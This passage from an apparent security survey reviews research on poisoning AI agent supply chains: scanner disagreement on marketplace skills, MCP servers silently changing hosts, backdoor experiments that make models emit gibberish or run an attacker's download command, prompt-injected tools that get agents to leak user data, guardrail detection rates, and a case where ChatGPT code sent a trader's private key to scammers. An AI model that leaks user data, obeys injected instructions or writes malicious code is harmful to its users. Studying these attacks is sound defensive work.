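ClawHub uses three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses what a skill's instructions would allow an agent to do. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and for the foundation behind OpenClaw, compared the scanners' results for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, but 81.9% of those had a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, 0.69% of the total.

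Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal flagged 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their overlap would have been about 16%.

The low agreement between VirusTotal and the static scanner is more surprising, since they flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434). Both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected if each had flagged skills at random.

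Of the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. This is only weak evidence that VirusTotal is better at finding malicious skills, because the language model that classified them was given the scanners' results. SkillSpector is also designed to identify risky permissions, which many legitimate skills need.

A dataset builder who excluded every skill that any scanner flagged would lose over half of ClawHub, but excluding only the skills that all three scanners flagged would keep more than 99% of it, including most of the 206.

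### Servers that change behind the same name

Even a correct verdict can go out of date if the server later changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or internet address between versions, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the name and other identifiers stayed the same.

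Many silent changes must have been harmless, since rewording a description counts as one. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine and doesn't claim that they were malicious, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so an operator can rewrite a server's instructions to the model without leaving a trace there. Toucan tested servers in its first stage but recorded trajectories in its fourth, so a server could have changed after passing the test.

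Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model, and found none. This suggests that crude attacks are rare, but the search used fixed patterns that a disguised instruction would evade. He could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, so the upper limit on the share with obvious hidden instructions is about 0.09%, rather than the 0.03% he calculates from all 14,353 servers.

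Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. Someone else could claim those repositories' addresses and replace the skills without changing the listings. One of the skills had been installed more than 1,000 times.

### How closely marketplaces resemble registries

| | Package registries | Agent marketplaces | Basis for the comparison |
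|---|---|---|---|
| Share malicious | Hundreds of npm's 30,000 daily uploads | 0.16–12% of skills, depending on the study | Measured, by different methods |
| Batch uploading | 341 Lazarus packages from 32 originals | 85 of 157 malicious skills from one actor | Measured |
| Reuse of names | Imitations and takeovers of trusted packages | Brand imitation; 370 MCP servers that changed host | Measured for imitation, assumed for takeovers |
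| Review before listing | Automatic scanning on npm since July 2026 | Varies by marketplace | Mostly from the operators' own descriptions |
| Speed of removal | 92% of reports to PyPI handled within a day | No measured times | Assumed |

Agent marketplaces most resemble package registries in batch uploading, which takes little effort on either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a marketplace that accepted uploads from any account more than a week old.

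The shares of skills and packages that are malicious are harder to compare. GitHub's figures suggest that at least about 1% of new npm uploads are malicious, which is within the range for skills. But GitHub counts new uploads, while most of the skill studies count what was on a marketplace at a particular time. Duan and colleagues scanned over a million packages in the registries and found 651 malicious ones, a share below 0.07%. A skill may therefore be more likely to be malicious than a package, although the studies also define malice differently.

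Koc and colleagues describe ClawHub as scanning and evaluating skills before publication, but Pandey and colleagues found no mandatory review in its documentation. Either way, the public snapshot contained 206 skills with malicious verdicts. Liu and colleagues say neither of the marketplaces they studied enforced vetting, though Pandey and colleagues report that skillsmp now scans skills when users install them.

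None of these studies measured how long a malicious skill stayed online. The three-month undetected window that Liu and colleagues mention is roughly the time between the introduction of skills in October 2025 and their own crawl, not a detection time for any particular skill. They reported all 157 skills, and the marketplaces took down 147 before the researchers submitted their paper and the rest later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found 8 of their 76 still available when they published. These counts can't give detection or response times without upload, report and removal dates, so applying PyPI's times to skills would be a guess.

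Removing a listing may also leave copies of the skill elsewhere. Liu and colleagues count a skill as dealt with if a marketplace stopped indexing it, even though its GitHub repository may remain. Many skills are on several marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from four sources, and only 238,180 were distinct. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes attackers who put the same installation file in seven places so that removing one left the others available. Bae and Yagemann checked copies of Go modules after takedowns, but no study has done this for skills.

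Malicious listings also aren't evidence that anyone has poisoned a dataset. The malicious skills in these studies can't have affected Toucan, because its builders collected the servers four months before skills were introduced. The crawl for The Stack v3 also ended before skills were introduced. Later crawls could include malicious skills, since Holzbauer and colleagues found more than 136,000 skills on GitHub.

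Toucan could still contain data from a hostile MCP server, and in experiments, researchers have used tools to poison trajectories. The dataset keeps each server's original description, tool list and tool outputs, so an auditor could search them for hidden instructions even if the server has since changed or disappeared.

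## Experiments on how many poisoned samples a model needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1% or more. For StarCoder2-15B's training set of 913 billion tokens, 0.1% would be nearly a billion tokens of planted text, and attackers would have to plant more as training sets grew. If a model instead learns a backdoor from a fixed number of samples, a larger training set gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because developers collect the data from more places.

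### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

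The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They compared the perplexity of text generated from 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

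The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens for each parameter, so the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20 \times 13\ \text{billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The attack worked about equally well even though the share differed by a factor of about 22.

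In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and the timing of the poisoning during pretraining made little difference.

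The figure of 250 was found for gibberish and doesn't carry over to German, though. In one test, Pythia reached a high success rate after four batches of only poisoned text, or about 4,100 samples at 1,024 per batch. (A batch is the group of samples that a model processes before each update.) Fewer might have been enough if they had been spread across more batches, because each poisoned sample had less effect when many shared a batch.

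Gibberish is also among the easiest behaviours to teach, since any nonsense will do. To leave out a password check, a model has to recognize where the check belongs and write code that otherwise works. Neither of the pretraining experiments tested anything like this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes attacks that steal data more plausible but doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough.

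Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a curve to the attack success rate,

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

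where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned samples. For 80% success, the curve gives about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Other formulas might fit equally well, so it is a summary of these runs and not a general law.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, again with 1,000 to 100,000 samples in total. The learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, mattered more. Across the settings tested, the number of poisoned samples needed ranged from 20 to 90.

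The poisoned share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured the relative increase in their perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Their shares were larger than those in backdoor experiments. At 0.00016%, the damage would presumably be too small to notice, so developers can't expect a drop in general quality to warn them of a backdoor.

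### Poisoning models that read and write code

Attacks on code models are older. In 2021, Schuster and colleagues made two code-completion models recommend an insecure form of encryption, according to *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026). The attack wasn't very stealthy, because the bad advice appeared whenever a programmer used an encryption library. Cotroneo and colleagues later used no trigger and simply replaced safe code in training examples with vulnerable code, according to *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025).

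The most detailed counts come from experiments on models that describe code instead of writing it. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to summarize Java functions. The poisoned samples were meant to make the model give a fixed, false description whenever a function contained the trigger, a line that had no effect on the program. A reviewer who relied on such summaries might approve malicious code.

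With 10,000 training samples, one poisoned sample had no effect. In nearly every test, the attack's success rate rose from zero to above 80% as the number of poisoned samples increased from three to nine. Wang and colleagues then tried 20 poisoned samples in much larger datasets. They chose 20 because half of the repositories in their data source contribute at least that many functions, so one repository could supply all the poisoned samples.

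| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 samples | CodeT5, 454,451 samples | CodeT5+, 300,000 samples | CodeT5+, 454,451 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line every time | 82.9% | 2.16% | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| A line that varied within a pattern | 51.8% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| A line that a model wrote for each sample | Under 2% | 0% | 49.4% | 0.02% |

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, poisoning 20 of 454,451 samples implanted only a weak backdoor, though they describe that number as enough. The best result was 14.1%, and the other five were below 3%. PLBART did not learn the backdoor from 20 samples even when the dataset had only 100,000.

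These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs a strictly constant number of poisoned samples. Increasing the clean data by about half almost eliminated most of the backdoors. One possible explanation is that 20 poisoned samples is close to the minimum, where small changes have large effects. The runs were also noisy. CodeT5's success rate with the patterned trigger was about 10% at 250,000 samples, lower than at 300,000.

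Wang and colleagues' training settings helped the attacker too. Their models went through the data ten times and updated after every sample. With ten poisoned samples in 10,000, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32. Pythia's batches are 32 times larger than that, so a count of 8 or 20 from these experiments is weak evidence of how many poisoned samples an attack on pretraining would need.

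Tran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write vulnerable Python when the surrounding program had the layout that a common formatting tool produces. Many developers run such tools automatically, so the attacker never has to put a trigger in anyone's prompt.

The poisoned models wrote vulnerable code for 67% to 95% of prompts with the trigger on test programs similar to the training data, depending on the type of vulnerability. The range was 1% to 83% for randomly chosen real programs. The unmodified model also wrote vulnerable code in up to 17% of the same tests. Poisoning reduced general coding ability somewhat, lowering scores on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, by 2.5 to 11.6 points.

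Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it for others to download, rather than planting files in someone else's corpus. Their training sets had roughly 14,000 to 33,000 samples, about half of them poisoned, so the success rates don't show what a few hundred poisoned files could do.

One of Tran and colleagues' failed attempts is more informative about corpora. When they combined the poisoned data with over 100,000 ordinary code samples from The Stack, the model behaved much like the original, even though it had seen at least 6,800 poisoned samples. They attribute this to the imbalance between poisoned and ordinary samples. Another likely reason is that a fifth of the ordinary samples paired the trigger's layout with harmless code, which taught the model the opposite association. The attack worked only when they controlled the order of training, which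 someone who plants files in a public corpus can't do.

An ordinary-looking trigger is therefore a trade-off for the attacker. Users will supply it without the attacker's help, but the clean data may contain thousands of examples in which the trigger is followed by normal behavior. The attacker would then need more poisoned samples for a larger corpus.

Success rates for poisoned code models also need to be compared with a clean model's. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched unpoisoned models, including StarCoder and GPT-3.5, for trigger-like patterns. They found that these accidental backdoors were common but weaker than planted ones. For example, a variable name that often appears in buggy training examples might make a model misjudge any program that contains it.

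### Agents that learn from poisoned trajectories

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied agents that learn from recorded tasks, which is how developers would use a dataset like Toucan. They fine-tuned existing models on trajectories from two benchmarks, τ-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests with tools such as an order database, and WebArena, where it navigates websites. When the agent encountered a trigger, the backdoor made it send the user's information to an attacker's server and then carry on with the task.

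In the simplest test, the attacker supplies some of the training trajectories. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 clean trajectories from τ-Bench plus different numbers of poisoned ones.

| Poisoned trajectories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0% |
| 80 | 1.02% |
| 100 | 97.13% |

Someone who tested only 80 poisoned trajectories would have concluded that the attack hardly worked, but with 100 it was almost certain to succeed. For WebArena, where the clean dataset had about 45,000 samples, the attack first had an effect at 225 poisoned samples and reached a 99.1% success rate at 454.

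Boisvert and colleagues didn't hold the number of poisoned samples fixed while changing the amount of clean data, so their thresholds, though similar to Souly and colleagues' result, could depend on either the number of poisoned samples or their share. The difference would matter for a dataset like Toucan, whose average server contributed about 240 of the 119,000 trajectories that its builders used for fine-tuning. A hostile server with that many would exceed both thresholds by number, but its share would be only 0.2%, far below the 2.5% that worked in τ-Bench.

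Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned trajectories, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The success rate also depended on the trigger. In WebArena, replacing a natural-sounding trigger with a random string of the same length reduced the rate from 98.2% to 8.4%.

### Poisoning the tools instead of the dataset

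In Boisvert and colleagues' most realistic test, the attacker has no access to the dataset and controls only a tool or web page that the stronger model (the teacher) uses during recording. The attacker puts an instruction there telling the teacher to send data to the attacker. If the teacher obeys, the second model (the student) trains on the teacher's mistake.

For τ-Bench, the hostile tool appeared to keep compliance records, and it poisoned 200 of 4,000 trajectories. For WebArena, the instruction was in a hidden part of the page. During collection, one model labelled each recording with a goal and another scored how well the recording matched that goal, but 1,242 of the 54,000 samples that passed these checks were still poisoned.

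After fine-tuning, the student leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tests and 91.65% of WebArena tests when it encountered the same instruction. Its success rate on τ-Bench tasks also rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer looking only at task scores would have thought the new data helped.

This could be ordinary prompt injection, in which a model obeys malicious instructions in something it reads. To test this, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instruction to the student without the poisoned training. It obeyed 17% of the time in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena. The training made the student more vulnerable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the poisoned trajectories, because fine-tuning on clean trajectories might also make a model more willing to follow instructions in tool output. A student trained on the same number of clean trajectories would be a better comparison.

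The result depends on the teacher model, because a teacher that does not follow the injected instruction produces no malicious demonstration. The WebArena teacher was Llama-3.1-70B. Developers who record a model more resistant to injection would collect fewer poisoned trajectories from the same hostile tools.

### What the guardrails caught

Boisvert and colleagues also checked whether four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, could find the poisoned samples before training. When the attacker had supplied the trajectories directly, none of the four caught more than 8% of them. The results for the hostile tool and web page were more varied:

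| Guardrail model | Web: poisoned samples caught | Web: clean samples flagged | Tool use: poisoned samples caught | Tool use: clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

The best result is AprielGuard's on web data, with no false alarms. Filtering at that detection rate would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples, more than the 225 at which the attack first had an effect.

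GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because it reacted to addresses and credit card details, which are normal in these conversations. Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the step with the malicious instruction. They calculate that 158 of the 200 poisoned trajectories would survive. That number is probably too high, because a builder who discarded every flagged trajectory would also remove poisoned ones that the guardrail had flagged for the wrong reason, though they would lose half the clean data too.

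The two guardrails that Boisvert and colleagues used to monitor the finished agent did little better. One of them, LlamaFirewall, reduced the web attack's success rate from 91.65% to 84.55%, but neither affected the tool-use attack.

They also tested Watch the Weights, a method that looks for unusual activity related to the changes fine-tuning made to a model. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. Its baseline for normal activity came from somewhat different data, so legitimate tasks registered as unusual.

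Most of these guardrails evaluate text largely in isolation. A classifier that isn't given the user's request may be unable to distinguish sending a customer's address to a delivery company, which is normal, from sending it to an unknown server.

### A backdoor that begins in pretraining and ends in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a pretraining backdoor could make an agent do something harmful, which Souly and colleagues hadn't tested. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent run a fixed command that would download and run an attacker's program.

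Two kinds of trigger gave very different results. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some companies' computers. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the final success rates were:

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
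| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these results, a test counts as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. This is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If an agent has probability $p$ of producing the command on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{32}$. If $p$ is the same for every prompt, 92.7% corresponds to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.3%. The true average rates per attempt could be higher if some prompts were much more vulnerable than others.

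The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and models trained on clean data never produced it at all. Success also depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. With the same model size, trigger and amount of poison, the success rate was 92.7% for one style of document and 3.2% for another.

Hu and colleagues then used less poison on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. With 0.1% poison, or roughly 500,000 documents, this run gave 20.0%. With 0.01% poison, the result was 0.8%, and with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%. The difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is probably noise, since each level had a single run and about 1,000 test prompts.

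Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. Souly and colleagues' poison reliably produced gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' produced the command for about one prompt in 70, even with 32 attempts. This suggests that harmful actions can take far more poison than gibberish, at least with this trigger, although the experiments differ in other ways, including the clean training that followed Hu and colleagues' poisoning.

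An attacker may have to publish many more poisoned documents than the attack requires in the training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that a comment on a web page ends up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 comments to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which could be done with automated posting. Getting 500,000 in would take about 385 million comments.

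### How backdoors fade under clean training

After Pythia had learned a backdoor that made it switch languages, Souly and colleagues continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly. In one test the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further reduction took longer than the last. The speed depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread across batches, but with only three cases they found no clear rule.

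Experiments with later fine-tuning give conflicting answers:

| Study and backdoor | Later clean training | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia switching to German | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Fell to almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo switching to German | 100 German questions with English answers | Fell below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama obeying harmful requests | 100,000 ordinary samples | Fell to almost 0% |
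| Boisvert and colleagues, leaking user data in τ-Bench | Up to 5,000 ordinary samples | Stayed above 90% |
| Tran and colleagues, writing insecure code | 8,000 secure programs | Changed from 72–98% to 60–98% |
| Hu and colleagues, running a command (file-path trigger) | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Changed from 92.0% to 92.7% |

The two German examples make clean training look more effective than it would usually be. The later data trained the models to answer German questions in English, which directly counteracted the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could choose such data only by luck.

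Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, may leave the backdoor intact. Boisvert and colleagues gave a poisoned agent three rounds of it on 200 clean tasks. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during these rounds, so the agent never received a penalty for leaking data. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would still have earned the full reward.

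The Llama result is the best evidence that ordinary clean data can remove a backdoor, but removing it took up to 100,000 samples. Boisvert and colleagues used at most 5,000 in τ-Bench, and they started with models whose training data was 25–50% poisoned, far more than the minimum. A backdoor that had barely formed might fade sooner. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that how attackers train a backdoor can affect how well it survives.

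However, the StarCoder2 models were trained on repeated passes through the data, so a poisoned file would have appeared again late in training, with little clean text after it to weaken its effect.

### What may not carry over to frontier models

None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest in Hu and colleagues' follow-up had 4 billion. Within that range, Souly and colleagues found no sign that larger models need more poisoned samples, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models learned the backdoor better from the same data. But the most capable models are much larger, and many are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Souly and colleagues tested only models that use all of their parameters.

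Large models also train on far more text per parameter. StarCoder2-15B processed at least 4.1 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 270 per parameter. Souly and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, and at most 40 for their smaller models. The extra clean text might weaken a backdoor, though StarCoder2's repeated passes over its data might partly offset this.

Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues didn't include this stage. It could remove the effect of poisoned samples from the general web, or strengthen the effect of a poisoned file that had passed as high-quality code.

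The experimenters also put their poisoned samples directly into the training data. An attacker's files would first have to get past filtering and deduplication, and varying them enough to pass might make the pattern harder to learn. In Wang and colleagues' tests, triggers that varied from sample to sample generally worked less well than fixed ones.

The largest gap is that no one has measured how many planted files would make a model pretrained on a public code corpus write insecure code, for example by leaving out a password check. Souly and colleagues planted gibberish and German, and Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. Tran and colleagues got a model to write vulnerable code, but they used thousands of poisoned samples and had full control of the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues say that planting subtle vulnerabilities that fit the program an agent is editing remains an open problem.

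## Signs of poisoning in deployed models

Nobody has publicly traced a backdoor in a production model to scraped code. People have described several incidents as poisoning of this kind, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

### The script that emptied a wallet

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on Solana, a blockchain. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the conversation. ChatGPT first wrote a script for the wrong blockchain and then a harmless general script for Solana. The trader replied that the script had to buy from Pump.fun, a popular trading platform.

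Pump.fun has no official trading API (an interface that lets other programs use a service). The next version of the script ChatGPT wrote for the trader used an API on a scammer's domain and sent it the private key to the trader's wallet, which gives whoever holds it full control of the wallet. The script had syntax errors, so the trader debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran, and about $2,500 was gone within 30 minutes.

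The scammers had posted documentation for their API on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a platform for API developers. The documentation offered a way to buy tokens from Pump.fun on Solana, and its wording closely matched the trader's request.

ChatGPT probably found the address by searching the web, though. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, a screenshot of the conversation includes a list of sources, which suggests a live search. The dates also fit. The scammers registered the domain about two months before the theft, but the training data for GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's main models at the time, ended in October 2023. GPT-4o couldn't have learned the address unless OpenAI had added newer data in an update. Chen and colleagues' audit excludes material from search engines, so the case that motivated it probably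 falls outside its scope.

The scam also continued after the publicity. Gridinsoft's copy of the domain record dates a replacement domain to November 23, two days after the trader reported the theft. Chen and colleagues found the scam still operating there in August 2025.

### Turning scam pages into coding requests

To find out whether models produce such addresses without a search, Chen and colleagues built a program called Scam2Prompt. They started with two blocklists, of 187,555 and 119,828 addresses, and kept the 28,570 pages that still worked. The program gave each page's visible text to a language model and told it to write short programming requests that would lead another model to that page. One request was for a Python script to mix Bitcoin (obscure where the coins came from) through a particular service.

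GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for more than 265,000 of these requests. Scam2Prompt collected the web addresses in the code and checked them with three detection services, ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. It counted code as malicious if any of the three flagged any address in it. This rule catches more scams than requiring the services to agree, but it also includes the false alarms of all three.

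On average, 4.24% of the generated programs were malicious, with rates from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the requests and which one answered them. The risk in everyday use is probably far lower, because every request was based on a scam page and meant to lead back to it.

All four models produced a malicious address for 3,150 requests, or about 1.2%. Chen and colleagues selected from these requests and removed any that weren't normal coding tasks, which left a benchmark of 1,377. They gave it to seven models released in 2025.

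| Model | Malicious, all requests | Refused | Malicious, completed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

The newer models answered only requests that had already produced malicious addresses from four other models, so the results don't mean that the newer models were three to eleven times worse than the older ones. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test.

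GPT-4o's results are a better comparison. Its rate on the benchmark was initially 100%, because only requests that had produced a hit from it were included. When Chen and colleagues ran it again two months later, its rate was 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. The selection of requests could also explain part of the drop, since some of the original hits would have been luck and unlikely to recur. Compared with that 50%, four of the seven newer models were only slightly better and three were clearly better. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead came from refusals. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was small enough to be chance.

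General safety filters missed most of the malicious programs. Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4% of them and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none, presumably because a scammer's address looks much like any other. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check its addresses reduced its rate of malicious programs from 50% to 29%.

### Where the addresses came from

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam pages had contaminated the models' training data. Their main evidence is that the four models, from three companies, produced many of the same malicious domains, including 2,029 that all four produced. They attribute this overlap to the companies having collected data from the same public web.

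But the models had also received the same requests, many of which contained the answer. Of the 3,150 requests that worked on all four models, 1,991 named a known scam address or domain, so a model only had to copy it. The benchmark includes 342 requests of this kind, and its other 1,035 supposedly don't mention a scam site.

Even when a request doesn't include an address, a model can often guess one from the service's name. The name of the Bitcoin-mixing service YoMix.IO is already a web address. The blocklist had a slightly different address for it, so Chen and colleagues apparently treated the request as one that didn't name a scam site. All four models used the domain in the service's name and added "api" before or after it, as many real services do, so a model that had never seen the site could have written the same code. When Grok later answered the same request, it labelled the address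 as assumed and told the user to check the documentation.

Models also invent web addresses for legitimate companies. When Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* tested GPT-4.1 models with simple questions about where to log in to 50 brands, 28 of the 97 domains in the answers were unregistered, parked or inactive. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (2026), from a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used prompts designed to make models invent addresses. Two models produced 2.1 million addresses for 913 brands. About 37% led nowhere, and threat-intelligence services flagged 0.61% as malicious.

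Unit 42 then watched the unregistered domains and saw attackers register some of them 18 to 51 days after the models had produced them. In these cases the models can't have learned the addresses from the attackers' sites, which didn't exist yet. (This doesn't establish that the attackers got the idea from a model. Someone who wants to impersonate a bank may think of the same obvious name.)

An address can also become malicious after a model has learned it. Suppose the address of a small weather company's API appears in hundreds of GitHub projects in 2022. The company closes, its domain expires, and a scammer buys the domain in 2024. A model trained on those projects would recommend the scammer's address even though nobody had poisoned the training data, and a malware scan in 2022 could not have caught it.

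The models' training dates are weak evidence against contamination as the main cause. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have the oldest training data, which ends in October 2023, but they produced malicious addresses slightly more often than Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3, whose data runs to mid-2024. Scam sites tend to be short-lived, so many of the pages in the audit were probably newer than OpenAI's data. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have collected more scam pages. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for the similar rates is that the models guess addresses from names.

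They also found 62 domains that were missing from their blocklists and that a blocklist's maintainers later confirmed as scams. They infer from the models' training dates that these sites had probably been active for more than a year. That follows only if the models learned the addresses in training, which is the point in question.

Registration dates would be the easiest thing to check. If a scammer registered a domain after a model's training data ended, the model didn't learn it from the scam. Researchers could also invent services with similar names and count how often models generate an address for them. If the rate were as high as for real scams, fabrication would explain most of the scam addresses and contamination would explain little.

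To settle the question, researchers would need a model with public training data, such as StarCoder2. They could run the audit on it, search the data for each malicious address, and train a second copy without the documents that contain those addresses. If the second copy did not produce them, the first had learned them from those documents. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can do this for GPT-5 or Gemini.

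Even then, the result might not be poisoning in the sense of an attack on the model. Many scam pages target people, and a model that repeats one has learned false information without acquiring a hidden trigger.

### Deliberate attempts

The Solana scammers may have been trying to get their API into AI training data. Netcraft, which interprets the campaign this way, reports that they promoted the API with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. Several fake accounts with detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable coding activity shared a trading bot that contained the API. But the same preparations would also persuade human programmers, whose money the scammers could take immediately.

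Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs that AI coding tools had been used. Those copies would stay online even if GitHub removed every fake account.

Poison Fountain, a project that Futurism covered in January 2026, openly targets training data. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and AI crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of faulty code. There is no public evidence that it has changed a model. Since the faulty code has no trigger, it would probably have to make up a noticeable share of the training data to do much damage.

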